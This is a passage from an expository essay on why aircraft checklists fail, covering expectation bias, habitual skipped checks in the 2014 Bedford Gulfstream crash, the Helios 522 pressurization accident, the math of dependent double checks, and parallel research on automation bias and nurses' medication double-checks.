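Nearly all the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said that running a checklist often became an automatic routine, which some called a "sing-song". The pilot hears the challenge and replies from memory, much as a driver can cover a familiar stretch of road and remember none of it afterward. Practice makes any skill automatic in this way. Barshi (2021), in *Insight*, a column for pilots, points out that airlines want experts who work quickly and without effort, yet ask them to run the checklist slowly and with full attention. Researchers have described several specific ways in which these routine checks go wrong.

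Because of expectation bias, a pilot tends to see a control in the position where it almost always is. Many of the pilots interviewed for the 1990 study had looked at an item in the wrong position, perceived it as right and answered accordingly. Degani and Wiener give the example of a pilot who sees the flap handle at five when it is at zero, because it has been at five at this point on every other flight.

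Barshi notes that this bias usually works in our favor, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a control is set wrong on one flight in 1,000, and a pilot glancing at it misreads it one time in 100. In 100,000 flights, the control will be wrong 100 times, and the pilot will see that it is wrong 99 times. But the pilot will also misread a correctly set control as wrong 999 times. When the control looks wrong at a glance, it is therefore about ten times more likely that the pilot has misread it than that it is wrong. A pilot who trusts experience over the glance will nearly always be right, but will miss nearly every error the checklist is meant to catch unless they stop and look properly.

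Expectation can even override a decision the crew has just made. In one report to NASA, two pilots preparing to take off at maximum weight on a hot day worked out that they needed flaps 5 instead of their usual flaps 1. Both acknowledged this, but they then set the speeds and the flaps for flaps 1 and confirmed flaps 1 on the checklist. One of them noticed the error halfway down the runway and moved the flap handle.

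The captain who looked at the switch and called it "on" is the most likely case of looking without seeing in the 2010 observations. He reported the switch's usual state because he expected to see it, and a short glance does not correct that kind of error. Telling him to look at the switch would not have helped. According to Dismukes and Berman, the eyes must rest on an item for at least about 300 milliseconds for the brain to process it adequately.

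Pilots can confuse today's check with an earlier one, an error psychologists call source memory confusion. A pilot has a real memory of setting the flaps, but it comes from another flight. Crews on short routes may have set the same control only a few hours before, and every occasion looks alike. A pilot who answers from such a memory is sincere and may be quite certain.

**Trading accuracy for speed.** Laboratory studies show that people make more errors as they respond faster, and Degani and Wiener applied this to a pilot scanning a panel in a hurry. The reply in under a second at Dallas would be an extreme case. In the 2010 study, 15 of the 60 flights were running late, but their crews did not deviate significantly more often than the others. Lateness is a crude measure of hurry, though, since a crew may be on time because it is rushing. Berman and Dismukes still considered rushing a serious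 cause of deviations, and thought that pilots and airlines may not fully appreciate its effect.

Dismukes and Berman traced what followed from the 518 deviations on 31 of their flights. In 460 cases, or 89%, they could find no effect beyond a slight weakening of the safeguards. Twelve deviations led to further errors. Another 44 put the aircraft into a state that the crew needed to correct, such as a wrong speed or a misconfigured system. Only five of these were deviations in checklist use.

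A pilot who answers "set" without looking usually notices no consequence, because the item nearly always is set. This is good news about the aviation system, but it means pilots don't learn from careless checks as they do from handling the controls badly, which they feel when the aircraft bounces on landing. A pilot's checking can therefore deteriorate over months without his knowing. Degani and Wiener compared it to driving without a seat belt, which most drivers know is dangerous although their own experience has never shown it.

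The effects of expectation, false memory and missing feedback grow with each uneventful flight, unlike those of fatigue or distraction, which come and go. A crew's long record of correct checklists is therefore no evidence that it is still checking.

### Evidence since 2020

Barshi wrote in 2021, without giving figures, that recent reports to NASA showed an increase in checklist errors. Some crews found the flaps wrongly set after rolling onto the runway, and others climbed away with the pressurization off. Pilots send in these reports voluntarily, so a rise may reflect more reporting as well as more errors. He also mentioned, again without figures, NASA studies that tracked pilots' eyes in flight and found that pilots do not always look where they should and sometimes look without seeing.

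Eye-tracking should improve on Berman's reliance on head direction. Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, put 19 first officers in a Boeing 737 simulator as monitoring pilots. The captain, who was secretly working with the researchers, made deliberate mistakes. In one test he called for a flap setting at about 190 knots, well above its 170-knot limit. The first officers who handled such problems successfully appeared to look longer at the relevant displays and to shift their attention between displays as the problem changed. This fits the idea that people who look in the right place catch more. But the sample was small, and the experiment tested the monitoring of a flight in progress, not answers to a checklist.

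*From Gaze Allocation to Scan Sequences*, a study of simulated landing approaches, reports in its research review that experienced pilots usually scan their instruments in a more organized way than novices and concentrate more on the relevant ones. Scanning instruments on approach gives pilots constant feedback, because the needles move and the pilot has to respond. Checking a switch that is in the same position every day gives them none, which may be why practice improves their instrument scanning but makes them less attentive when they check switches.

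Sarter (2024) reviewed the field for the FAA in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* and concluded that data on how pilots divide their attention among the displays were still limited. She listed the difference between fixating on something and processing it as a gap in the research. An eye-tracker could have shown that the captain was looking at the switch, but not whether he took in its position.

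### Lapses and shortcuts

An observer in the jumpseat may not be able to tell whether a pilot forgot an item or decided to skip it. Dismukes and Berman therefore did not try to sort the deviations they saw by intent, and they had no opportunity to ask the crews about them afterwards. They believed that most were unwitting, but the true proportion is unknown. In the earlier study of airline flights that they cite, intentional noncompliance was the largest of five categories, at 54% of errors.

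Failing to start a checklist is almost certainly a lapse of memory, at least at large airlines. *Cockpit Interruptions and Distractions* (Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi, 2001) shows how easily such lapses arise. It compares the manual's preflight flow of more than 50 actions with what happened in the cockpit on 20 flights of one airline's Boeing 737s. Almost every action depended on something outside the pilots' control, such as refueling, the weather or late paperwork. Gate agents and flight attendants also interrupted with questions. After each interruption, the pilot had to remember where to resume a habitual sequence, and habit did not help with that.

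Reciting a list from memory is a deliberate breach of the rules, as Dismukes and Berman note. They add that reading a very familiar list line by line feels cumbersome and slows the crew down, often when it is in a hurry. Berman and Dismukes similarly observe that many people find it hard to make themselves check something carefully twice within a short time, because it feels like a waste of attention. Degani and Wiener saw pilots replace the official replies with a thumbs-up or phrases such as "we are OK". They thought some of these pilots wanted to sound individual or highly competent. They placed this kind of misuse in a "middle ground" between error and sabotage, because the pilot intends the shortcut but means no harm.

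Answering without looking is the hardest to classify. The pilot might have decided to save a second, or might have replied before thinking. Answering this way might not even break a rule, because written procedures are often vague about whether the pilot must look at an item again or may answer from having just set it. A few items can only be answered from memory, such as whether the ground crew has signaled that its equipment is clear.

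One kind can also turn into the other over time. On a busy day, a pilot may choose to answer one familiar item from memory, with good reason to think it is set. Nothing goes wrong, and after hundreds of repetitions he does it without deciding to. He would probably then say, as the three Dallas crew members did, that he always checks.

### Does "complacency" explain anything?

Pilots and investigators often call all this complacency. In one report that Degani and Wiener reprint, a crew took off with the flaps up after the first officer forgot to read out the flap item. The first officer blamed a call from the control tower. The captain said they were behind schedule and that, with such a competent first officer, he had become "a little complacent". Someone could look for tower calls and schedule delays on other flights. Complacency is harder to look for, because the main evidence that the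 captain was complacent is that he missed the flaps, and a state of mind inferred from an error can't be used to explain that error.

The professor at the Detroit hearing had used "complacency" to mean an effect of very reliable equipment, which evidence could support or refute. One of the 2010 findings fits this well. Monitoring pilots had to call out when the aircraft was 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude, just before an automatic chime sounded. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots missed this call, or made it only after the chime, about a third of the time. They suggest that trust in a very reliable chime may be part of the reason. But they point out that the pilot has only a few seconds to make the call, usually while doing something else, so the figure is also consistent with overload.

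Crews that made many checklist deviations before take-off tended to make many afterwards, with a correlation of 0.54. Some crews were evidently stricter than others throughout the flight, perhaps partly because they were more disciplined. But this correlation accounts for only about 29% of the variation, and conditions that lasted the whole flight could also have contributed to it.

The second result is that the eight crews on their first flight together averaged 22.4 deviations of all kinds, against 14.2 for the rest. With so few crews, the difference was only marginally significant, and for checklist deviations alone it was not significant. These figures don't support the idea that the main problem is pilots relaxing their guard as they grow used to each other.

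Dismukes and Berman consider discipline and professionalism essential but not sufficient, and they expect little from simply urging pilots to follow procedures. Their account of how checks fail explains why. A pilot who looked at the switch and saw what he expected believes he checked it, as does one who mistakes a memory of yesterday's check for today's. Neither will think a warning against complacency applies to him. The warning can influence only a pilot who knows he is cutting a corner, and after hundreds of uneventful flights he has reason to think it does not matter.

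## A check skipped by habit: the Gulfstream crash at Bedford, 2014

On the night of May 31, 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet tried to take off from Hanscom Field in Bedford, Massachusetts, with its gust lock on. The lock's hooks hold the elevator, ailerons and rudder still so that wind can't damage them while the aircraft is parked. All seven people on board died. A locked elevator had also caused the 1935 crash after which the Army Air Corps wrote its checklists. The Bedford pilots had checklists, and a recorder on their aircraft held data on how they had prepared for their previous 175 take-offs.

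### Eleven minutes without a checklist

The G-IV's manual calls for five checklists before take-off, according to the NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015). About 11 minutes passed between the passengers' boarding and the turn onto the runway. On the voice recording the pilots discuss a phone call and the taxi route, but neither mentions a checklist. Three steps in the manual would have exposed the lock:

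1. While starting the engines, the pilots should release the lock by pushing down a red handle next to the flap handle.
2. After starting them, one pilot should make a flight-control check, moving the elevator, ailerons and rudder all the way in both directions. None of the three can move freely with the lock on.
3. At 60 knots on the runway, the pilots should confirm that the control column has moved back from its forward position, because the airflow lifts a free elevator.

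The third step was only a note in the manual and was not on the short card in the cockpit. But according to their training material, the pilots should have abandoned the take-off if the column had not moved by 80 knots. The NTSB thought they were probably not watching for this because they had never experienced a locked elevator on a take-off. They lowered the flaps after starting the engines, so they were evidently setting up the aircraft from memory and missed one handle.

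The pilots also had two unplanned clues. As the jet turned onto the runway, a message about the rudder appeared. The co-pilot asked whether the captain was using the rudder pedals, and they carried on because the manual required no action for that message. Then the throttles stopped after about half their usual travel. The captain engaged the autothrottle, which pushed them further, and said he couldn't get any more by hand, but the co-pilot did not reply.

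The captain discovered the lock only when he tried to raise the nose. He said seven times in 13 seconds that the lock was on. One of the pilots apparently tried to free the controls by cutting their hydraulic power, which works on a parked G-IV. Gulfstream estimated that releasing the lock at 150 knots would have taken a push of about 189 pounds on the handle. The NTSB calculated that the crew could still have stopped on the pavement by both braking and cutting engine power within about 11 seconds of the captain's first remark. They braked after 10 seconds and cut engine power after 14. The jet ran into a ravine and burned.

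As at Detroit, Dallas and Madrid, the technical backup had also failed. The gust lock should have kept the throttles within about 6 degrees of idle, where the engines would produce too little power for the plane to gain much speed. On nine other G-IVs, investigators found that the throttles could move 18 to 24 degrees with the lock on. Gulfstream had used a review of drawings to show that the design met the rules. The FAA accepted the review, and neither required a test. The NTSB concluded that an interlock working as intended would most likely have prevented the accident.

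### The 175 take-offs before

The jet's quick access recorder, which copies flight data onto a removable card, held data on 176 take-offs from August 31, 2013, to the accident. The same two pilots made all of them. They made a complete control check before two of the 175 earlier take-offs and a partial one, covering one or two of the three controls, before 16. Before the other 157, they did not move any control through its full range.

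According to the NTSB, 98% of the take-offs took place without a complete flight-control check. The 157 take-offs with no check at all are more relevant to the gust lock, because it holds all three controls and even a partial check would have revealed it. The last partial check came 12 flights before the accident.

On each earlier take-off the elevator began to move at about 60 to 80 knots, so the lock was off every time and skipping the check did no harm. The data can't show whether the pilots had ever forgotten the lock at first and then released it while taxiing.

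This habit is documented independently of the accident, unlike complacency that is inferred from the error itself. The NTSB called the omission "intentional, habitual noncompliance", but conceded that it had little hard evidence about the pilots' motives and did not know whether they consciously skipped the check that night. It thought they had probably decided to skip it at some earlier point, and that skipping it then became their normal practice.

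There is some evidence of such a change. A contract pilot who had flown with the captain several years earlier told investigators that the captain made a full control check before each of their flights, though even then he didn't use a formal item-by-item checklist. The captain seems to have stopped using the list before he stopped doing the check.

### How an omission becomes normal

A control check is useful only on the rare flight when something is wrong with the controls. The Bedford pilots were making about 230 take-offs a year. If they forgot the lock once in 1,000 flights (an invented figure), more than four years would pass, on average, between flights on which the check would have found it. On every other flight, skipping the check saved a little time and had no effect they could notice. Pilots in this position come to see the check as unimportant and put their effort elsewhere,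 and their practice moves away from the manual, which the NTSB calls procedural drift.

A colleague who expects the check and asks about it can interrupt the drift. Large airlines regularly pair pilots who have not flown together before, so each has to follow the common procedure. The two Bedford pilots had flown all of the jet's hours together in 2014 and 84.5% of them in 2013. The NTSB thought such a pair could easily drift from procedure together. That is plausible, but it rests on one crew with no comparison group. Dismukes and Berman found more deviations among airline crews on their first flight together. Both may be right if familiar partners make fewer slips but are less likely to question a shortcut they share.

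Everyone who assessed the operator, SK Travel, missed the habit. Its manual required pilots to complete all checklists and warned that they could be fired for willfully disregarding procedures. It passed voluntary safety audits in 2010 and 2012. The second auditor wrote that "best practices are consistently employed", but had not observed a flight, because none was scheduled. Both pilots completed simulator training in September 2013, and nearly all of the recording was made after that. Robert Sumwalt, a member of the NTSB's board, wrote that they could not have passed while leaving out the checklists or the control check. So they knew the procedure and could follow it when an examiner was present.

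Interviews would probably not have exposed the habit either. The three Dallas crew members sincerely testified that they always checked the flap indicators, and pilots who know they are skipping a check have a reason not to mention it. The recorder's data did not depend on pilots' memory or willingness to talk, but SK Travel had no program for reading it. The chief pilot, who was responsible for enforcing the company's procedures, was the co-pilot on the accident flight.

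The flight recorder can capture a control check because the pilot has to move the controls, but it could not have shown whether a pilot who answered "flaps set" had looked at the gauge.

### How often other crews skip the check

The NTSB found no figures on how often business-jet crews made the control check, so it asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) to calculate them from recorded data. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft of more than 30 types between 2013 and 2015. Its definitions are close to the NTSB's, but it also counts the spoilers (panels on top of the wing) on aircraft whose manufacturers require crews to check them.

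| Control check before take-off | Bedford crew, 175 earlier take-offs | NBAA sample, 143,756 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2 (1%) | 118,375 (82.34%) |
| Partial | 16 (9%) | 22,458 (15.62%) |
| None | 157 (90%) | 2,923 (2.03%) |

The NTSB had suggested that the Bedford crew might not be an outlier. Many other crews also cut the check short, but the Bedford pilots left it out altogether far more often than average. The average can still hide a few crews who behave as they did. If all the flights without any check came from crews with the Bedford pilots' habits, and every aircraft flew equally often, about nine of the 379 aircraft would account for those flights.

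The data can't show whether this is so. *Bad Habits* (Werfelman, 2016) reports the study under a subheading about nearly a fifth of pilots "habitually" neglecting the check, but the NBAA counted flights, not pilots, and had removed the operators' identities. The 17.66% of flights that were noncompliant could come from a minority of crews who nearly always cut the check short or from most crews doing so occasionally. Rob Mark, a business-jet pilot writing in *Flying*, points out that the anonymity also hides the reasons for noncompliance. Operators would be unlikely to share their data without anonymity.

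The true rate across business aviation may well be higher. According to the NBAA, only 1% of business operators had a program for monitoring flight data, and those that did were probably more careful than the rest. On the other hand, in some of the partial checks, the pilot may have moved a control almost far enough. The analysts allowed for sensor accuracy and for differences in how mechanics had adjusted the controls, but they noted that manufacturers describe the check in different ways.

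News of the accident had little lasting effect. Before the accident, crews made no check at all on an average of 2.80% of flights. After June 2014, when the NTSB's preliminary report revealed that the Bedford crew had made none, the rate fell to 1.47%, but by the end of 2015 it had risen to 2.03%. The overall rate of noncompliance was 17.66% up to the final report in September 2015 and 17.58% in the three months after it.

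A similar omission occurred in July 2024, when a Hawker 900XP tried to take off with its flaps up from Telluride, Colorado, more than 9,000 feet above sea level. According to AIN's *Flap Setting Error, Checklist Failure Led to Hawker 900XP Excursion at Telluride* (2026), the jet needed between 6,448 and 7,035 feet of runway with the flaps set and at least 7,912 feet without them. The runway was 7,111 feet long, and the tailwind exceeded the aircraft's limit. The manual required the crew to set the flaps before take-off and check them again on lining up. The NTSB found that the crew had not discussed checklists or settings between engine start and the attempted take-off. The pilot abandoned the take-off about halfway down the runway, and the jet ran off the end without injuring anyone. The recorder at Bedford showed that the omission there was habitual, but a single flight can't show whether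 that was true at Telluride.

A crew can also read the wrong list. AIN's *Falcon 10 in 2023 Excursion Attributed to Misconfigured Thrust Reversers* (2025) describes a crew who used a training checklist on a real flight, left the thrust reversers stowed and overran the runway in Panama City, Florida. David Bjellos, who manages a corporate flight department, wrote for Flight Safety Foundation that training managers believed well over half of corporate operators flew with modified checklists. But their pilots typically trained on the manufacturer's version, which he considered too long and better suited to engineers. A good performance in the simulator may therefore be even weaker evidence of what a crew does in its own aircraft.

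### The argument over flows

The Bedford crash also intensified an older dispute over whether pilots should set up the aircraft from memory, in a "flow", and then verify it, or read each item before acting on it, a method called challenge-do-verify. James Albright, who favors challenge-do-verify for nearly every list, cites the accident in arguing against colleagues who rely on flows. But the Bedford pilots used neither method. They ran what Albright (2018), in *Checklist Discipline*, calls a silent-memory checklist, which he considers equivalent to none. They would have caught the lock with either method if they had carried it out properly.

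Albright's best argument comes from his time in a Gulfstream IV flight department that used flows. After engine start, the flying pilot raced through the items, then answered the list as fast as the other pilot could read it, usually without looking. The reader was too busy reading to look either. Sometimes they reached the runway without all the fuel boost pumps on. He blames expectation bias and the feeling that the work is done once the flow is finished. In challenge-do-verify, the reader can go no faster than the other pilot can carry out each item. In the airline observations of 2010, answering without looking was the second most common checklist deviation, which supports his description.

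Albright (2018) also disputes that reading every action aloud is slow. In the Gulfstream IV, he measured an average of 3 minutes 14 seconds for a flow followed by the list (do-verify) and 2 minutes 55 seconds for challenge-do-verify. Since he might have been biased, he asked two pilots of a smaller jet, the G150, to time both methods. They took 2 minutes 17 seconds with do-verify and 1 minute 33 seconds with challenge-do-verify. Do-verify crews go through every item twice, which would explain the difference.

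The timings are fair for one list run from start to finish, but they don't measure the time two pilots save by dividing the work during a flow. The G150 crew also read the same 16 items under both methods, although a list that follows a flow can be much shorter.

The main argument for do-verify is that it provides an independent second look, which Albright acknowledges challenge-do-verify lacks. The second pass sometimes catches errors, as when the airline crew found its navigation radio untuned.

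Albright's evidence on accuracy is thin, and his accounts of it differ. In one, mistakes with challenge-do-verify were "rare". *Checklist Discipline* describes a month of flows with an occasional missed item, followed by a month of challenge-do-verify with none. Albright (2018) reports two months of cataloging errors, then a year without errors. He doesn't give the number of flights or errors. The same pilots used flows first and challenge-do-verify second, so they may have improved through practice or because they knew he was keeping track. He calls the results anecdotal and accepts that one airplane and three pilots are too small a sample to settle the question.

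He also relies on an FAA instruction that one pilot should read nearly every checklist while another confirms and responds. But that instruction covers who speaks, and a do-verify crew can follow it just as well. After Bedford, the NTSB asked the International Business Aviation Council, which sets the audit standard SK Travel had passed, to have auditors look for a "challenge-verification-response" format. In that format, one pilot reads an item, the crew verifies it and the other pilot responds. The action may come before or after the reading, so the NTSB did not endorse his view either.

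The choice between do-verify and challenge-do-verify depends largely on how often the second pass catches items missed in the flow. In the earlier invented example, an independent check cut the rate of unset items from one flight in 1,000 to one in 100,000, and challenge-do-verify would have to be extremely reliable to match that. But if pilots answer from memory so often that the check catches only half the omissions, the rate is one in 2,000, which a crew reading line by line could plausibly beat. The FAA considers do-verify riskier, but neither the FAA nor Albright gives rates for either method.

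## A switch missed at every check: Helios 522 and the value of a second checker

Helios Airways Flight 522 left Larnaca, Cyprus, for Prague via Athens on August 14, 2005, with 121 people on board. A switch above the pilots' heads was in the wrong position, so the cabin did not pressurize properly as the Boeing 737 climbed. The pilots lost consciousness, and the autopilot flew the plane to Athens and circled nearby until the fuel ran out. The plane crashed, killing everyone on board. A preflight procedure and two checklists should have led the crew to the switch, and on both checklists the second pilot was supposed to confirm what the first had checked.

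### Three procedures and a green light

The engines supply air to an airliner's cabin, and an outflow valve lets some of it escape. A computer adjusts the valve when the pressurization selector is in automatic, but a pilot has to do it when the selector is in manual. *Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (2006), by the Greek accident investigators (AAIASB), traces the wrong setting to a few hours before departure. Cabin crew had reported bangs from a door, so an engineer tested the cabin for leaks and had to put the selector in manual to do it. Under the maintenance manual, he then had to restore the aircraft's "initial condition", but the three steps it listed did not include returning the selector to automatic.

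The engineer said he had no doubt that he had reset the switch, but the investigators concluded that he had not. A memory chip showed that the system was in manual mode during the climb, with the valve fixed at one angle. The pilots had no reason to select manual themselves.

The first officer was responsible for the pressurization panel during the preflight procedure. Such a procedure typically has 40 to 80 actions. The panel alone had eight items, and the selector was the last. A green light marked "manual" was on beside it. The investigators thought the light should have been clearly visible, but green does not normally signal a problem in a cockpit, and pilots rarely see that light on.

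The before-start checklist came next. Item 12 of 25 was "air cond & press". The reply covered the air-conditioning units and the air supply from the engines, then ended with "set", which stood for all eight items on the pressurization panel. Many pilots told the investigators that when they said "set" they had checked only the cruising and landing altitudes. These change from flight to flight, whereas the selector is almost always in automatic. A pilot could therefore give the reply in good faith without having looked at the selector.

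The after-take-off checklist began with the same item, and the answer was again "set". Crews run this list while raising the gear and flaps, monitoring the climb and talking to controllers. Boeing had revised the list in June 2005, but Helios had not updated its copy. The revision named the engine air supply and the air-conditioning units, not the selector, so it might not have helped.

The voice recorder kept only the last 30 minutes of a flight that lasted almost three hours, so nobody knows whether the pilots read the two lists aloud, what they answered or whether the captain looked at the panel. The AAIASB had to reconstruct the missed checks from the procedures, research on human error and the first officer's training file, in which examiners had repeatedly noted trouble with checklists.

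In December 2005 the investigators recommended that Boeing add a checklist line naming the selector. The following June, the FAA ordered a change to the 737's flight manual instructing crews to have the selector in automatic before take-off. The investigators also wanted an indicator that would better hold the pilots' attention. Boeing objected that changing the color of the light could make crews think something else had failed.

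### A horn with two meanings

About five minutes after take-off, at 12,040 feet, a horn sounded because the cabin air had become as thin as it is at 10,000 feet. On the 737, the same horn served as the take-off warning, the type of alarm that failed at Detroit, Dallas and Madrid. Pilots nearly always hear it on the ground, when they test it or when the flaps are wrongly set, and they learn to react by pulling back the throttles.

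The Helios crew appear to have done just that. They briefly disconnected the autopilot and pulled back the throttles, then re-engaged the automatic systems and kept climbing without putting on their oxygen masks. The captain radioed the airline to report a take-off configuration warning, which cannot occur in flight, and a problem with the equipment cooling. The thin air had probably triggered the cooling alert as well. When the passengers' oxygen masks dropped, another light came on overhead, but the pilots were already busy with the cooling system.

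The pilots' last transmission ended less than eight minutes after the horn began. Lack of oxygen impairs judgment before it causes unconsciousness, so the longer they misread the horn, the less able they were to correct themselves. A second pilot normally protects against the first one falling ill, but here the lack of oxygen affected both.

Other crews had confused the two warnings before. Irish investigators had asked for a separate warning light, and Boeing replied in June 2003 that it had no plans to offer one.

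### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose two people each miss 10% of errors. If their checks are independent, the second person misses 10% of the errors that the first one missed, so together they miss 1%. If the second person always misses what the first one misses, the pair still misses 10%.

Real checks fall somewhere in between. Let *p* be the share of errors each person misses, and *d* the share of cases in which the second person simply repeats the first one's result. The pair then misses *dp* + (1 − *d*)*p*² of all errors. With *p* at 10%, this gives:

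| Cases in which the second person repeats the first one's result | Errors both miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 10% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| All | 10% |

If the second checker repeats the first one's result in even one case in ten, the pair misses nearly twice as many errors as two independent checkers would.

The Helios procedures called for five checks of the selector. The first officer was to check it once before the flight, and each pilot was to check it on each of the two checklists. If each check missed a wrong setting 10% of the time, all five would miss it once in 100,000 times if they were independent, and one time in ten if they were fully dependent. The true rates are unknown, but in 2002 Boeing told an airline that it was receiving more and more reports of crews who had not set up the pressurization panel correctly. These reports should have been extremely rare if such checks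 were independent.

### What makes two checks dependent

Two people can make the same mistake without influencing each other, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of all errors are so obvious that nobody misses them, and each person independently misses 20% of the rest. Each person misses 10% of all errors, but both miss the same 2%, twice the 1% expected if all errors were equally hard to spot. On Flight 522, both pilots had the same inconspicuous green light and the same vague word "set".

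Both pilots had also found the selector in automatic on almost every flight they had made, so expectation bias would push them toward the same wrong answer.

The way crews run a checklist can add to this. The pilot reading the list usually hears the answer before looking at the control, and the card shows the correct answer next to the challenge. That pilot can then look to confirm "set" instead of asking what position the switch is in. Trust in a colleague has a similar effect. The captain who took off without flaps attributed his complacency to having a very competent first officer.

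Rank matters later, once someone has noticed an error and has to say so. It may be one reason why, in the 2010 observations, first officers caught fewer of their captains' deviations than captains caught of theirs. Some of the Helios captain's Cypriot colleagues found him abrupt and complained that he interfered with first officers' duties, though the non-Cypriot pilots the AAIASB interviewed had no such difficulty. His first officer that day was Cypriot, but without a recording nobody can tell whether the captain's manner kept him from speaking up.

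### Two-person crews and single operators

Two people may also rely on the same machine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's reports instead of checking other available evidence. Skitka et al. (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, link it to people's general tendency to take the path of least mental effort. In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues tested whether a second person reduces automation bias.

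The researchers first needed to know whether an aid makes people less watchful. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students worked alone on a computer task modeled on flying. They kept a moving target centered with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced all but six of these 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid still performed better overall, with 89 correct responses compared with about 84.

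In the next experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. All of them had the aid and knew that it could be wrong, but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. On average, participants missed 1.85 of those events and followed 3.25 of those instructions. Working in pairs made no significant difference to either number.

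These averages combine the pairs with the students who worked alone, so they could mask a small benefit, but probably not a large one. If students working alone missed about 1.85 events out of six, or 31%, two independent watchers would both have missed about 10%, or 0.6 events. With 48 crews of each kind, a gap that large would probably have been statistically significant.

Still, this was a hard test for the second person. The "co-pilot" had to work on 75 multiplication problems while monitoring, and only the "pilot" could press the buttons. The pairs had a few minutes' practice and no checklist that told them who should look at what and when. Skitka reports that automation bias also persisted in a parallel simulation the researchers ran with professional pilots. But every crew in that simulation had two pilots, so it can't show whether two do better than one.

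One possible explanation is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort on a shared task. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as when working alone. In the earlier example, if having a partner makes each person miss 32% of errors instead of 10%, two fully independent checkers will together miss about 10%, no fewer than one person working alone.

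The researchers also told some students that they must verify every instruction from the aid, and they added the word "verify" to each of its messages for half of the crews. Neither change had a significant effect. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

### Double-checking medicines

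Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a child receives it. This is closer to a checklist item than the students' task was, because both nurses must confirm one specific thing. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer compared each dose with the patient's records to find errors, without knowing how the nurses had checked it.

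The observers separated independent checks from "primed" ones, in which the first nurse shares information that may influence the second. The second nurse might hear the calculated dose, for example, before working it out. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses:

| Type of check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

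The nurses therefore almost always followed the rule but hardly ever checked independently. For these doses, double-checking had no significant association with errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so primed checks could still have a modest benefit. The sample of 36 doses is far too small to judge independent checks.

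For the other 1,577 doses a double-check was optional, and nurses chose to make one for 416. For those 416, the odds of an error were 29% lower, a statistically significant difference, and the errors were potentially less serious. A nurse who asks for an optional check may be unsure about the dose and want an answer, and the colleague may then look harder. But nurses who volunteer for extra checks may be more careful in general, and an observational study can't fully separate the two explanations.

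*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes the primed check as "performative at best". The study, based on observation and interviews on children's wards, found that the check had become a way to get the two required signatures when staff and time were short. Some nurses saw no point in repeating a check on a familiar medicine for a familiar patient. One said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Expectation bias similarly leads pilots to assume that a familiar switch is still set correctly.

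The systematic review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends making the second check independent by having the second nurse start from the original order and compare it with the prepared medicine before learning what the first nurse found. That takes time. Even the mostly primed checks that Westbrook and colleagues observed averaged 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

Other hospital research doesn't settle how much an independent check would help. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a 30% lower risk of omitted doses with double-checking. It also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that two checkers make fewer errors than one, partly because most of the studies did not establish whether the checks were independent.

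### Why keep the second person?

None of this shows that one person would do as well as two. In the table above, a second checker who repeats the first one's result half the time still cuts missed errors from 10% to 5.5%. That reduction may be well worth a few seconds in a cockpit, where the second pilot is already there, even if it would not justify six minutes of a nurse's time.

The second person can also help after every check has failed. In December 2004, eight months before the Helios crash, NASA circulated a report from a 737 pilot whose crew had heard the same horn in flight and mistaken it for the take-off warning. The cabin was losing pressure too slowly for them to feel it in their ears. The first officer happened to remember the horn's other meaning. Otherwise, the pilot wrote, they might have gone on looking for the wrong fault until they passed out. In another incident, a senior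 cabin attendant kept telling the pilots what was happening in the cabin, which Irish investigators considered a major factor in the safe outcome.

The first officer remembered something the other pilot had not, and the cabin attendant could see something that was out of the pilots' view. Both were useful because they had different information, whereas a second pilot who has just heard the word "set" has none to add.

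The person who came closest to finding the fault on Flight 522 was an engineer on the ground, who had tested the cabin that morning and spoke to the captain by radio during the climb. He could not make sense of the report about the cooling lights, but he had used the pressurization panel a few hours earlier. According to the statement he gave police five days after the crash, he asked the captain to confirm that the panel was set to automatic. By his account, the captain replied by asking where the equipment cooling circuit breakers were. Nobody recorded the call, and the AAIASB's summary of the statement he wrote immediately after the crash does not mention his question about the panel.

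## Changing what the pilot must say and do: spoken values, pointing and shorter lists

A pilot who hears only the word "set" doesn't learn what position a switch is in. An airline can fix this by printing a reply on the card that states the position, which costs far less than changing the aircraft. Degani and Wiener ended their 1990 report with 16 guidelines for designing and using a normal checklist, and published a revised set of 11 in *Cockpit Checklists* (1993). They based the guidelines on their cockpit study and on general research into memory and attention, but did not test whether crews made fewer errors with a redesigned card.

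Many airlines rewrote their checklists using this guidance. Dismukes and Berman had the general impression from their flights that the lists had improved considerably, but noted that few studies had tested the assumptions behind any checklist design. Burian (2006), in *Design Guidance for Emergency and Abnormal Checklists in Aviation*, found that writers of emergency lists relied mostly on the needs of the aircraft's systems, on precedent and on their own judgment. The UK Civil Aviation Authority published two of the most complete guides available. CAP 676 deals mainly with emergency and abnormal checklists on paper, and CAP 708 with electronic checklists, including normal ones. Burian thought neither covered everything a designer of emergency lists has to consider.

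### Saying the value

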